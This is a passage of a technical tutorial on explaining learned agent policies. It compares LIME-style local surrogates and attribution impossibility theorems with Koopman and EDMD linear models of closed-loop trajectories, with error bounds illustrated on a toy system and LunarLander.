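*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) automates the choice of width. The user sets a target for R², such as 0.9, and the program searches for the largest width that reaches it, because a wider spread of samples makes the coefficients more stable but the fit less accurate. In the table above, a target of 0.9 gives a width of about 0.06 and a slope of +0.52, which is nearly right.

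The method relies on R² falling steadily as the width grows. Visani and colleagues observed this on a one-dimensional test function, but it does not hold in the running example, where widths of about 0.15 and about 2 both give an R² of 0.5. The rule selects the larger width, which gives a slope of −11.47. A high target R² avoids this problem in this case. Visani and colleagues also propose removing the penalty, because it is meant to handle noise and a fixed model's outputs contain none. That reasoning is sound, but Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty improved stability only slightly at small widths, because the few samples with any weight still do not determine the coefficients.

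Gaudel et al. and Tan et al. both change the sampling instead. S-LIME draws its samples at distances comparable to the width and weights them equally. If the model is differentiable, the coefficients approach the gradient as the width shrinks, so the surrogate approaches a tangent and has the same limitations. If the model is piecewise constant, like a random forest, the coefficients are zero once the width is small enough. The method does not apply to text, because a word can only be present or absent.

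One version of GLIME draws local Gaussian samples around the input. Another, GLIME-Binomial, builds LIME's weights into the sampling, so it draws samples more often where LIME would weight them more heavily. Tan and colleagues report that both needed only 200 to 400 samples for stable explanations. They also derive sample sizes sufficient for a given accuracy, which with d features grow like d⁹·2⁸ᵈ·e^(8/σ²) for LIME and like d⁵·e^(4/σ²) for GLIME-Binomial. These are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that LIME needs exponentially more samples, although the experiments give some support for this.

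Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, however. GLIME-Binomial converges to the same coefficients as LIME, only sooner, so whenever LIME's coefficients are misleading, GLIME-Binomial's are too. Its formula keeps each patch in place with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At the default width of σ = 0.25, a given patch would be removed about once in nine million draws, and a few hundred samples would almost all be copies of the original image. Runs could then agree without measuring any patch's effect. Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. GLIME scored 3.37 out of 5 and LIME scored 2.96.

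For discrete decisions, *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) samples around the boundary where the decision changes. Starting from points near x₀, it searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision, then for a small change that flips it back. It fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary. For a lander, this regression would describe when the main engine switches on.

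Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 combinations of a data set and a neural network. Its best version had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. One would expect those two to match, because GLIME repairs LIME by speeding up the same fit. The gap between ABLE and LIME was largest on a data set of forest cover types, where ABLE scored 0.972 with one network and LIME scored 0.026. A competing method did better than ABLE in two of the 18 cases. Average stability was closer, at 0.932 for the most stable version of ABLE, 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME. ABLE's fastest version took at most about half a second per explanation.

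These fidelity scores are not directly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's had a small radius. A fairer test would score every method on the same states. ABLE also needs a decision boundary, so it does not apply directly to continuous actions. When there are several possible actions, it finds a nearby change of decision, which may not be the dangerous one. For example, a lander may be close to switching between two side engines but a little further from cutting its main engine, which is the dangerous change.

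### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with better sampling, a linear model cannot match a nonlinear function everywhere. Han and colleagues show that LIME, SmoothGrad and six other methods all fit a linear model near the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and error measure they use. They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If d is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over the whole input space, then however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

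In the running example, the line u = −x misses the policy's action by at most 2 for x between −2 and 2, and no other straight line has a smaller worst error over this range. With this line in place of the policy, the environment follows dx/dt = −2x, so the state settles at 0. The real agent also has a resting point at 0, but it is the only one that the agent leaves at the slightest push. A linear surrogate can therefore minimise the worst error in the action and still lead to a different outcome.

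The theorem assumes only a reasonable measure of error. It rules nothing out when the model is itself linear, since d is then zero. It also doesn't rule out an accurate explanation in the neighbourhood that matters to the user. In practice, the user has to specify that neighbourhood first and then test the fit on fresh samples from it. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not hold back samples for such a test.

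*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about a different group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods compare the output at x₀ with the output at a baseline, such as an all-zero input or the average over the training data. They are complete, meaning the features' scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. They are also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

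With one variable, completeness alone determines the score. In the running example, with a baseline of 0, the score at x = 1 is 1, the policy's action there minus its action at 0. The policy u = x gets the same score. But raising x slightly makes the first policy push less and the second push more, so you can't tell from the score which way the agent will respond.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. Suppose a user must decide from the scores alone which of two descriptions, such as "rising" or "falling", fits the model near x₀, with a rule that must work for every model in the class. They prove that no such rule can beat random guessing. They assume that the feature can vary continuously around x₀, that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood, and that models in the class can change shape freely between the neighbourhood and those outside values, as neural networks of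 moderate size can.

This does not apply to LIME or to gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues treat separately as local approximations. These methods can work for questions about sufficiently small changes, but they fail for questions about changes outside their neighbourhood. The guarantee is also a worst case over all models in the class, so someone who knows more about a particular policy could do better. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a family of polynomial models and on eight standard data sets.

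Their alternative is to answer the exact question by querying the model repeatedly. To find out how the agent in the running example responds as x rises from 0.7, one can compute its action at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The actions are 1.057, 1.088, 1.071 and 1.000, a pattern of rising and then falling that no single coefficient can express. With many variables, this search takes a large number of queries, but it often remains practical for a narrow question about one or two of them.

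How informative a local explanation is also depends on what the user already knows about the policy. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines informativeness by how much an explanation narrows down the functions that the model could be. It finds that common local explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model, and become informative once the user can assume that the model is robust or simple. The bound M in the Taylor remainder is an assumption of this kind.

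Correlated features are a separate obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can rank the same features in different orders. The result therefore matters most for claims meant to hold after retraining, such as "this lander relies on speed more than on height". It does not rule out measuring how one fixed policy responds to each variable.

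### Checking an explanation from someone else

A regulator may receive explanations from a company without being able to run the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees a random set of inputs, with the model's decision and a local explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model within that region. An explanation fails if its classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the region, and the auditor wants to estimate how often this happens.

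To test an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs that fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more inputs as the regions shrink, and that in high dimensions the regions are often exponentially small. Suppose a region covers a tenth of the range of each of LunarLander's six continuous variables. If the agent's states were spread evenly and independently over those ranges, one in a million would fall inside the region, so an auditor with a million recorded states could expect only one for testing the explanation.

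The theorem is about classifiers and does not cover SHAP, whose explanations have no clear region. It does not rule out audits when the regions are large, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that an auditor with access to the model itself could avoid the problem. Passing the audit would be only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model's decisions and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also warn that providers can manipulate explanations. A developer can design a model so that perturbation-based explainers make it look harmless.

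Unlike this auditor, who must wait for recorded states to fall inside a region, the builder of an agent can generate as many states there as the test requires and query the policy on each. A regulator who was able to run the policy could do the same, even without access to its weights.

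## Fitting a linear model to the agent's trajectories

Tangents and LIME both describe the policy near one state. The agent's trajectory depends on the closed loop, x⁺ = F(x), and we can fit a linear surrogate to it directly. The fit needs recorded pairs of states one step apart, but not the policy's weights or actions. It also suits agents with discrete actions, because their states can still change gradually, as a lander's height and speed do while its engine switches on and off.

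### The Koopman operator

The theory behind these fits goes back to 1931, when Bernard Koopman proposed following observables, which are functions of the state, instead of the state itself. The Koopman operator K turns an observable g into a new observable, whose value at x is the value that g will have one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

Suppose the running example moves in Euler steps of 0.1, so that each step adds 0.1 times the rate of change. The loop is then

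F(x) = x + 0.1(x − x³) = 1.1x − 0.1x³

Applying K to the observable g(x) = x gives 1.1x − 0.1x³, and applying it to x² gives (1.1x − 0.1x³)².

The operator is linear even though F is not. For any observables g and h and any numbers α and β,

K(αg + βh)(x) = αg(F(x)) + βh(F(x)) = α(Kg)(x) + β(Kh)(x)

This holds for every F, because adding two observables and then moving the state gives the same result as moving the state and then adding them. But there are infinitely many observables. In the running example, advancing x brings in x³, advancing x³ brings in powers up to x⁹, and so on without end. A finite matrix is therefore usually only an approximation of K, and its error must be bounded separately.

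An eigenfunction is an observable φ that each step multiplies by a fixed number λ, its eigenvalue, so φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). In the continuous-time version of the running example, one eigenfunction is φ(x) = 1 − 1/x², which shrinks by a factor of e⁻² per unit of time from any start except 0. A start at x = 0.5 has φ = −3. One unit of time later, φ is −0.406, which corresponds to x = 0.843, the agent's actual position. The motion is exactly linear in φ even though it is nonlinear in x. But φ is infinite at x = 0, the boundary between the basins, and it has the same value at x and −x, so it doesn't distinguish the goal from the unsafe outcome. The sign of x does distinguish them, and it is also an eigenfunction, with a factor of 1, because no trajectory crosses 0.

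Koopman modes are the weights that turn eigenfunctions back into the state. If x = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …, then the state n steps later is

v₁λ₁ⁿφ₁(x) + v₂λ₂ⁿφ₂(x) + …

Terms with |λ| below 1 fade, and terms with |λ| equal to 1 persist. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, illustrate this with a linear system, x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.1y and y⁺ = 0.8y. Each step multiplies x − y by 0.9 and y by 0.8. Products of eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, so (x − y)², for example, has the eigenvalue 0.81, and (x − y)y has 0.72. These extra eigenvalues are genuine, but the state does not depend on them, and their computed modes were about 10⁻¹¹. An eigenvalue therefore matters for the state only if its mode is not negligible.

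### The DMD and EDMD procedures

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) began in fluid mechanics. Williams and colleagues generalised it to extended DMD (EDMD), which replaces the raw states with a chosen list of observables, called the dictionary. The procedure has five steps.

1. Record pairs of states (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the state one step after xᵢ. They may come from one long run or many short ones.
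2. Choose a dictionary ψ₁, …, ψₙ and evaluate it at every recorded state. The values at xᵢ form column i of a matrix Ψ_X, and the values at yᵢ form column i of Ψ_Y.
3. Compute K = Ψ_Y Ψ_X⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. This matrix minimises the sum of squared gaps between Ψ_Y and KΨ_X. If several matrices fit equally well, the formula selects the one with the smallest entries overall.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K. The eigenvalues estimate those of the Koopman operator. The left eigenvectors combine the dictionary functions into approximate eigenfunctions, and the right eigenvectors give the modes.
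5. To predict a run, evaluate the dictionary at the starting state, multiply by K once per step and read off the state.

If the dictionary contains only the state variables, EDMD reduces to DMD. In *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013) warn that the resulting matrix may not be meaningful for nonlinear data. They also prove that, even for a nonlinear system, the matrix reproduces every recorded pair exactly if the starting states are linearly independent. LunarLander's state has eight entries, so a matrix can match eight such pairs perfectly whatever the lander did. Error on the fitted pairs is informative only when there are many more pairs than dictionary functions.

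### A near-perfect fit with the wrong outcome

To apply DMD to the running example, draw x uniformly from −1.5 to 1.5 and pair each value with 1.1x − 0.1x³. Over this range, x² averages 0.75, x⁴ averages 1.0125 and x⁶ averages 1.627. The best multiplier is the average of x·x⁺ divided by the average of x²:

1.1 − 0.1 × 1.0125 / 0.75 = 0.965

The surrogate is x⁺ = 0.965x. (Allowing a constant term changes nothing, because the data are symmetric around 0.) Its error in state x is 0.135x − 0.1x³, which has a mean square of 0.0026. The next states have a variance of 0.701, so

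R² = 1 − 0.0026 / 0.701 = 0.996

This surrogate has a single resting point at 0, which is stable because the multiplier is 0.965. The real loop has a multiplier of 1.1 at 0, so the agent moves away from 0 and ends at +1 or −1. Starting from 0.5, the surrogate is at 0.08 after 50 steps and the agent is at 1.00. The surrogate explains 99.6% of the variance but predicts the wrong outcome and the wrong stability at 0.

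R² is so high because the state hardly changes in one step, which makes the current state a good prediction of the next. The table compares four linear models over the same range of states.

| What the model predicts | Linear model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | x⁺ = 0.965x | 0.996 |
| Next state, assuming no movement | x⁺ = x | 0.995 |
| Change in one step | x⁺ − x = −0.035x | 0.26 |
| The agent's action | u = 0.65x | 0.55 |

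A model that predicts no change in the state scores almost as well as the best fit. The other three models describe the same closed loop. For example, substituting u = 0.65x into the environment's equation gives dx/dt = −0.35x, and an Euler step of 0.1 turns this into x⁺ = 0.965x. The linear policy is a poor copy, which is clear from the R² of 0.55 but not from the one-step R² of 0.996. Recording the state ten times as often would raise the one-step R² to 0.99997, but the outcome would still be wrong.

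A small absolute error has the same weakness. Redman made sure that every model fitted to the trained agents had a mean-squared reconstruction error below 0.01. The running example's surrogate would also meet that threshold, although errors in different units are not strictly comparable and Redman's models are richer. A better check is to score the predicted change, or to compare the surrogate with the no-movement model.

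### Adding observables

With both x and x³ in the dictionary, the model can predict the next x exactly, since x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.1x³ is a linear combination of the two. The next x³ is not a linear combination of them, and its least-squares fit on the same data is 0.332x + 0.590x³. The resulting matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.02 and 0.67. Because one eigenvalue is greater than 1, the model correctly predicts that the agent leaves 0, but its predictions never settle. Starting from 0.5, the predicted x passes +1 after about 24 steps and keeps growing, even though one-step predictions of x from real states are exact.

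The model goes wrong because its second entry stops being the cube of its first. After one step from 0.5, the first entry is 0.5375, whose cube is 0.155, but the second entry is 0.240. The usual remedy is reprojection, which keeps the predicted state and recomputes the other observables from it. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) gives reprojection as one reason to include the state variables in the dictionary.

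In the running example, reprojecting after every step recovers F exactly. Reprojecting after every four steps gives resting points at 0 and ±1.07, and the outer two are stable, so the model reaches roughly the right outcomes. But recomputing x³ is nonlinear, so the combined predictor is no longer linear, and the eigenvalues of K do not determine where it settles. Anyone who reports an accurate long forecast alongside the eigenvalues therefore has to state how often the forecast was reprojected. The interval need not be fixed. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes a method that reprojects only when the forecast's estimated uncertainty exceeds a tolerance.

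### Three dictionaries on the Duffing oscillator

Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, compare dictionaries on a two-dimensional relative of the running example. The Duffing oscillator has a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, with

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −0.5x₂ + x₁ − x₁³

Friction brings almost every run to rest at a position of +1 or −1. Mezić and colleagues simulated one step of 0.25 time units from each of 25 starting states on a grid, with both variables between −2 and 2. They fitted three models, one using polynomials up to degree four, one using 100 random sine and cosine features, and one using 100 radial basis functions, which depend only on the distance from a chosen centre. All three models also included the state itself as a feature. For long forecasts, they reprojected every four steps.

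Every model roughly located the two stable resting points. The polynomials had the lowest average one-step error but poor long-term accuracy, so choosing a dictionary by one-step error would have selected the wrong one for predicting outcomes. The polynomials' errors were largest in two corners of the grid, where the fourth-order terms are largest. The radial basis functions did worst at points far from the training data. As in the running example, reprojection made the long forecasts nonlinear, which complicates these results.

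Mezić and colleagues attribute the polynomials' poor forecasts to a lack of invariance, meaning that advancing the polynomials one step gives functions the dictionary cannot represent. They cite the polynomials' large error on the training pairs as evidence. That evidence is weak in the first test, because 100 functions can usually match 25 pairs exactly and the 15 polynomials cannot. They then repeated the comparison with 225 pairs and dictionaries of increasing size. The errors of the other two dictionaries fell and levelled off, but the polynomials' training error kept growing with their degree, and their one-step predictions of the state eventually worsened too. Part of the growth in training error could come from scale, since x⁸ reaches 256 at x = 2 and errors in such terms dominate the sum. But scale alone does not explain the worse predictions, so the second test supports their conclusion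 that a larger dictionary can make a worse surrogate.

### Choosing a dictionary

*An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) describes the choice of dictionary as "often more art than science". When a linear model serves as an explanation, that choice also determines whether people can understand the model.

A linear model fitted to raw states is the easiest to interpret, because each matrix entry links one named variable to another. Colbrook and colleagues trace DMD to local tangents and short sampling intervals, so it is most defensible when all the data lie close to one resting point. Even then, the dictionary should include a constant. Suppose the running example's recorded states are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, around the goal. Fitting with a constant gives a multiplier of 0.80, correct to two decimals, and a resting point of 0.98. Without a constant,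 the line must pass through 0 and the multiplier is 0.993, so the agent appears to drift very slowly towards 0.

Polynomial terms are still readable, and Williams and colleagues recommend Hermite polynomials for data that are roughly normally distributed. But the number of terms grows quickly. LunarLander's eight state variables give 495 polynomials up to degree four, and so a matrix with about 245,000 entries. Knowledge of the system can keep the list shorter. For a pendulum, *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation* (Coote and Colbrook, 2026) suggests sines and cosines for the angle and functions suited to an unbounded range for the velocity.

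Radial basis functions suit data that fill an irregular region. Williams and colleagues used 1,000 of them, plus a constant, on 10,000 state pairs from the Duffing oscillator. One approximate eigenfunction separated the two basins and misclassified only 46 of the recorded states, all close to the boundary. The runs were short and few had reached a resting point, so the outcome could not be read from the last recorded state. The centres were chosen by clustering the data, which puts more centres where there are more data. This is efficient on average, but it gives the model the least detail in rare states.

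Time delays add earlier measurements to the current one. They help when the measurements cover only part of the state, since two successive positions give a velocity. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) also recommends them when a good nonlinear dictionary is hard to construct. *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016) applies DMD to such delayed data, which is called Hankel-DMD.

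Delays can supply nonlinear terms without anyone choosing them. In the running example, two successive states are x and 1.1x − 0.1x³, and their linear combinations are the same functions as those of x and x³. One delay therefore gives the same eigenvalues, 1.02 and 0.67, as adding x³ by hand. Redman used four delays for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and five for LunarLander. *On the Structure of Time-delay Embedding in Linear Models* (2019) describes the singular values of the data, which show how many independent patterns the data contain, as a practical guide to the number of delays. Colbrook and colleagues point out that no finite number of delays is guaranteed to make the model exact, contrary to a common misconception.

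With a learned dictionary, a neural network finds the observables while it fits K. The network can reach zero error by making every observable constant, because constants are trivial to predict. *Bilevel optimization for data-driven learning of Koopman embeddings using kernel-based autoencoders* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One keeps a fixed part in the dictionary, usually the state, and the other trains a decoder to recover the state from the observables. Coote and Colbrook add that learned observables can become nearly copies of one another, which makes the fitted matrix numerically unstable, so their training method penalises this. Learned observables are also the hardest to explain, because a coefficient on an unnamed network output has no plain meaning.

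### Choosing which runs to record

The recorded states can affect the fitted model as much as the dictionary does. If x is uniformly distributed between −a and a in the running example, the DMD multiplier is 1.1 − 0.06a². For the same agent, 0 therefore looks unstable when a = 1 (multiplier 1.04) and stable when a = 1.5 (multiplier 0.965), with the change at a ≈ 1.29.

A trained agent's ordinary runs cover a narrow range of states, because most of those states lie on the usual route or near the goal. Mezić and colleagues note that data from a single trajectory give only the eigenvalues that belong to motion on the attractor. Coote and Colbrook warn that highly correlated trajectories make the least-squares problem ill-conditioned, so small changes in the data can produce large changes in K. Using more varied trajectories often helps.

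Redman recorded 100 new trials at each training checkpoint. This is a reasonable way to compare an agent's typical behavior at different stages of training, but it gives weaker support for a safety claim about rare states. With a simulator, the builder can start short runs throughout the range of states in the claim, as Williams and colleagues did for the Duffing oscillator. They drew 1,000 starting states evenly from the square and recorded ten steps from each. Such a sample gives unusual states more weight than they have in normal operation, so the surrogate's average error on it doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts a typical run.

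## Bounding the prediction error

A fitted Koopman model can be wrong for two reasons. The dictionary may be unable to express what its own functions become one step later, or the recorded states may be too few to determine the best matrix. Let P replace any function with its closest match among the linear combinations of the dictionary functions, and let K̂ be the operator that EDMD fits from the data. For an observable g in the dictionary, the error is

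Kg − K̂g = (Kg − PKg) + (PKg − K̂g)

The first bracket is the projection error, which remains even with unlimited data, and the second is the estimation error, which shrinks with more samples.

In the running example, the surrogate x⁺ = 0.965x is the best fit that a dictionary containing only x can give with unlimited data from −1.5 to 1.5. Its error is therefore all projection error, with a root mean square of 0.051. With m random samples, the fitted multiplier typically differs from 0.965 by about 0.073/√m, which is 0.007 for 100 samples and 0.0007 for 10,000. Both are much smaller than the distance from 0.965 to 1. More data would therefore make people more confident in the false conclusion that 0 is stable.

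Both errors vanish if the dictionary is invariant. *Data-driven approximation of Koopman operators and generators* (Llamazares-Elias, Llamazares-Elias and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fit is then exact with probability 1, provided the samples are varied enough to tell the dictionary functions apart. For the linear loop x⁺ = 0.9x, one nonzero state and its successor are enough to recover 0.9. Such a dictionary is rarely available for trained agents, so both errors usually need a bound.

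### Convergence in the limit

*On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator* (Korda and Mezić, 2017) proves that both errors disappear in the limit. As the number of samples grows, the fitted operator approaches PK, the best approximation the dictionary allows. If the dictionary then grows without limit, the predictions approach the true ones over any fixed number of steps. The theorem assumes that the Koopman operator is bounded and that the dictionary functions come from an orthonormal basis. The running example meets both conditions if the dictionary consists of orthogonal polynomials of increasing degree.

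The theorem justifies the method but does not guarantee that any particular model is accurate. It gives no convergence rate, so a dictionary of 20 functions might be nearly good enough or far from it. It also takes the number of samples to infinity first and the number of functions second, whereas anyone building a model has a finite number of both.

The restriction to a fixed number of steps matters most for safety, because which attractor the agent reaches depends on its behavior over unlimited time. A dictionary that is good enough for 50 steps may not be good enough for 500, and Korda and Mezić write that accurate predictions over an infinite horizon "cannot be expected in general". They also average the error over the sampling distribution, so the theorem allows a large error in a small set of states at every stage before the limit.

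One test of the method used the map x⁺ = 2x² − 1 and a dictionary of polynomials up to degree eight. This map is simple enough to compute the infinite-data matrix from exact integrals and compare it with fits from samples. Forecasts from 100 samples were about as accurate as those from the infinite-data matrix, and with 1,000 samples the two were almost identical, though estimating the eigenvalues took far more samples. In a case like this, forecast error comes mainly from the limited dictionary, even with as few as 100 samples.

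### How much data an accurate fit requires

A bound for finite data comes from Nüske, Peitz and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Koopman-Based Prediction and Control*. Let M now be the number of dictionary functions, δ the acceptable chance of an unlucky sample, and ε the acceptable error in the matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in its entries. If the samples are independent, a sufficient number is of order

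M² / (δε²)

With M = 20, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is 400 / (0.05 × 0.01) = 800,000 samples, up to a constant. If the errors are equal, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to an error of 0.005 in each of the matrix's 400 entries. Doubling the dictionary size or halving ε quadruples the number of samples. For the 495 polynomials up to degree four in LunarLander's eight state variables, the same δ and ε give 490 million samples.

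The constant depends on how much the products of dictionary functions vary across the samples, and it grows when some functions nearly duplicate others. It can make the bound very loose. In the running example, about 20 samples are enough to get the multiplier within 0.035 of 0.965 with 95% confidence, but the theorem's constants give about 160,000. The gap arises because EDMD here divides one average by another, and the sampling errors in the two largely cancel, but the bound adds them up.

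Nüske and colleagues tested the bound on a random process that drifts back towards 0, using 500 simulated runs and monomials up to degree four. The method computes its result from two matrices of averages. The bound overestimated the error in individual entries of these matrices by a factor of two to three, and the error in a whole matrix by a factor of about ten. In a later experiment on control, they did not try to prove that their solutions were near-optimal, because the error bounds were still too large.

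Philipp, Schaller and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, derive sharper rates, which depend on how people collect the m samples.

| Source of the samples | Bound on the chance of an error above ε |
|---|---|
| Independent draws, bounded dictionary | c₁ exp(−c₂mε²) |
| One long run of a random system | c / (mε²) |
| One long run of a deterministic system | c / (m^α ε²), with α up to 2 |

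The constants differ between rows and depend on the system and the dictionary. The last two rows also require conditions on how quickly the influence of the system's past states decays, or on how much of the observables' variation is very slow.

Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.05% takes 100 times as many samples under the earlier bound, but only roughly twice as many under the exponential one. Greater accuracy still requires many more samples, since halving ε takes about four times as many.

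The rates for one long run are of limited use for agents because they assume that the run keeps sampling the distribution over which the error is averaged. In the running example, a run settles at +1, so nearly all its samples lie there, and a bound of this kind would cover only the goal. The theory suits systems that keep moving, such as the two that Philipp and colleagues tested. One was a simulated protein that repeatedly folds and unfolds, where the error fell at the predicted rate but was about ten times smaller than the bound. The other was a chaotic model of a flame front, where the error fell faster than for random systems, as predicted.

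*Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator* (Fassler, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes practical finite-data theory as incomplete in general settings. The paper proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, for several classes of system, including random ones. It also gives guarantees for a variant of EDMD that works when there are too few samples for an ordinary fit.

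The bounds of Nüske et al. and Philipp et al. cover only the estimation error, which is easy to overlook when a paper reports a bound on "the prediction error". Nüske et al. also prove that, given enough data, the fitted linear model's predicted trajectories will be close to those of the linear model that unlimited data would give. For the running example with x as its only observable, this would guarantee that the fitted model follows the path of x⁺ = 0.965x towards 0, whereas the agent itself goes to +1 or −1.

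### Testing whether the dictionary is invariant

Invariance proximity measures the projection error. For each observable g that the dictionary can express, one compares the part of Kg that the dictionary misses with the whole of Kg, and then takes the largest ratio:

invariance proximity = max over g of ‖Kg − PKg‖ / ‖Kg‖

A score of 0 means the dictionary is invariant, and a score of 1 means it misses some advanced observable completely. The dictionary spans a subspace of the space of all observables, and advancing every function in it by one step gives a second subspace. *Subspace Pruning via Principal Vectors for Accurate Koopman-Based Approximations* (2026) includes the theorem that the score, which is the worst relative error, equals the sine of the largest principal angle between the two subspaces.

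Mezić and colleagues illustrate the score with a system of two variables, each between −1 and 1:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.4(sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01x₂²

| Dictionary | Invariance proximity |
|---|---|
| 1, x₁, x₁² | 0 |
| 1, x₁, x₂, x₁² | 0.048 |
| 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² | 0.823 |

The smallest dictionary is invariant because x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ and x₁² becomes 0.81x₁². Adding x₂ introduces little error, since sin x₂ is close to a straight line in this range and x₁² is already in the dictionary. Adding x₂² introduces much more, because its next value is the square of the second equation's right-hand side, which contains terms such as x₁⁴ and x₁² sin x₂ that the dictionary cannot express. The largest dictionary therefore has a worst-case relative error of 82.3%, compared with 4.8% for the one without x₂².

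However, a dictionary can score well without being useful. The one that scores 0 leaves out x₂, so it cannot predict x₂. A dictionary that contains only the constant 1 also scores 0, for any agent.

In the running example, the worst-case relative error is 0.061 for the dictionary with x alone and 0.20 for the dictionary with x and x³. The second is still the better model for some purposes, because it predicts the next x exactly and correctly predicts that the agent leaves 0. Its worst error is in a different observable, roughly x³ − 1.14x. The first has a smaller worst-case error, but its model predicts the wrong destination from every starting point. Someone who cares about a particular observable should therefore check the error in that observable as well as the worst-case error.

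"Worst case" here means worst over observables, not over states. The norm in the formula usually averages over states, so the error at a particular state can exceed the score. Close to 0, for example, the surrogate x⁺ = 0.965x misses the next state by about 12%, twice its score.

People can compute the score from recorded data without knowing F. They fit EDMD once forwards, from each state to the next, and once backwards, from each state to the one before. If the dictionary is invariant, the two matrices are inverses of each other. The consistency index is the largest eigenvalue of the identity minus their product, and its square root is the invariance proximity on the data. In the running example, the forward multiplier is 0.965 and the backward one is 1.0324. Their product is 0.9963, so the index is 0.0037 and the invariance proximity is 0.061.

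Unlike the least-squares training error, the index does not depend on how people scale or combine the dictionary functions, so it is a fairer way to compare polynomials of different degrees. But like the training error, it is uninformative when there are only as many samples as functions, because both fits are then usually exact and the index is 0. For example, with x as the only function and a single recorded step from 0.5 to 0.5375, the forward multiplier is 1.075 and the backward one is 1/1.075, so the index is 0. The index works best on many samples that were not used to choose the dictionary.

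*Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026) also uses principal angles to test invariance, and combines them with projection-error bounds that can be computed. Many other bounds contain constants whose values are unknown for the system being studied.

### Average and uniform bounds

Most EDMD bounds limit an average error. The L² error of a prediction is the square root of its mean squared error over the sampling distribution. A bound on this error still allows large errors in rare states. If the overall L² error is 0.01, the L² error within a region that holds one state in 10,000 can be as large as 0.01 / √0.0001 = 1. In the running example, this is the distance from the boundary between the basins to the goal. The bound does not limit errors in regions where the sampling distribution has no weight.

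A uniform (L∞) bound limits the error at every state in a stated region. On the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the surrogate x⁺ = 0.965x has an L² error of 0.051 but a uniform error of 0.135, reached at the two ends. The uniform bound is stronger evidence for a safety claim because it does not depend on future states resembling the sample. Suppose a better model were within 0.01 of the running example everywhere. At x = 0.3 the agent moves up by 0.027 in one step, so the model predicts a rise of at least 0.017. Since this exceeds 0.01, a reader who knows only the model and its bound can be sure that the agent moves towards the goal. At x = 0.05 the real step is only 0.005, so the model might predict the wrong direction.

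According to Strässer and colleagues, the existing bounds on the full error of ordinary EDMD, with projection and estimation combined, hold only in the L² sense. Kernel EDMD makes uniform bounds possible. It builds the dictionary from the data by placing one function, such as a smooth bump, at each sampled state. With suitable kernels, the space of all functions that such bumps can approximate is itself invariant, even though the finite dictionary is not. Mezić and colleagues give the resulting bound on the full error as

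C₁h_Y^(k+1/2) + C₂h_X^(k+1/2)

multiplied by a number that reflects the size and roughness of the observable. Here k is the smoothness of the kernel, and h_X and h_Y are the fill distances of the sampled states and of their successors. The fill distance is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest sample. *Excitation of control-affine systems and Koopman error bounds* (2025) describes it as a measure of how well the samples cover the space. With 31 evenly spaced states from −1.5 to 1.5, no state is more than 0.05 from a sample, so h_X = 0.05. A thousand more samples near +1 would not reduce h_X at all, while under an average bound they could make the surrogate look better.

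*Two-component controller design to safeguard data-driven predictive control* (2025) contrasts this with the usual EDMD bounds, which hold only with a certain probability and assume independent draws or one long, representative run. The kernel bound requires neither, so a builder with a simulator can place the starting states on a grid. (A variant of the bound shrinks to zero at a chosen resting point, which helps in proving that a controller reaches it.)

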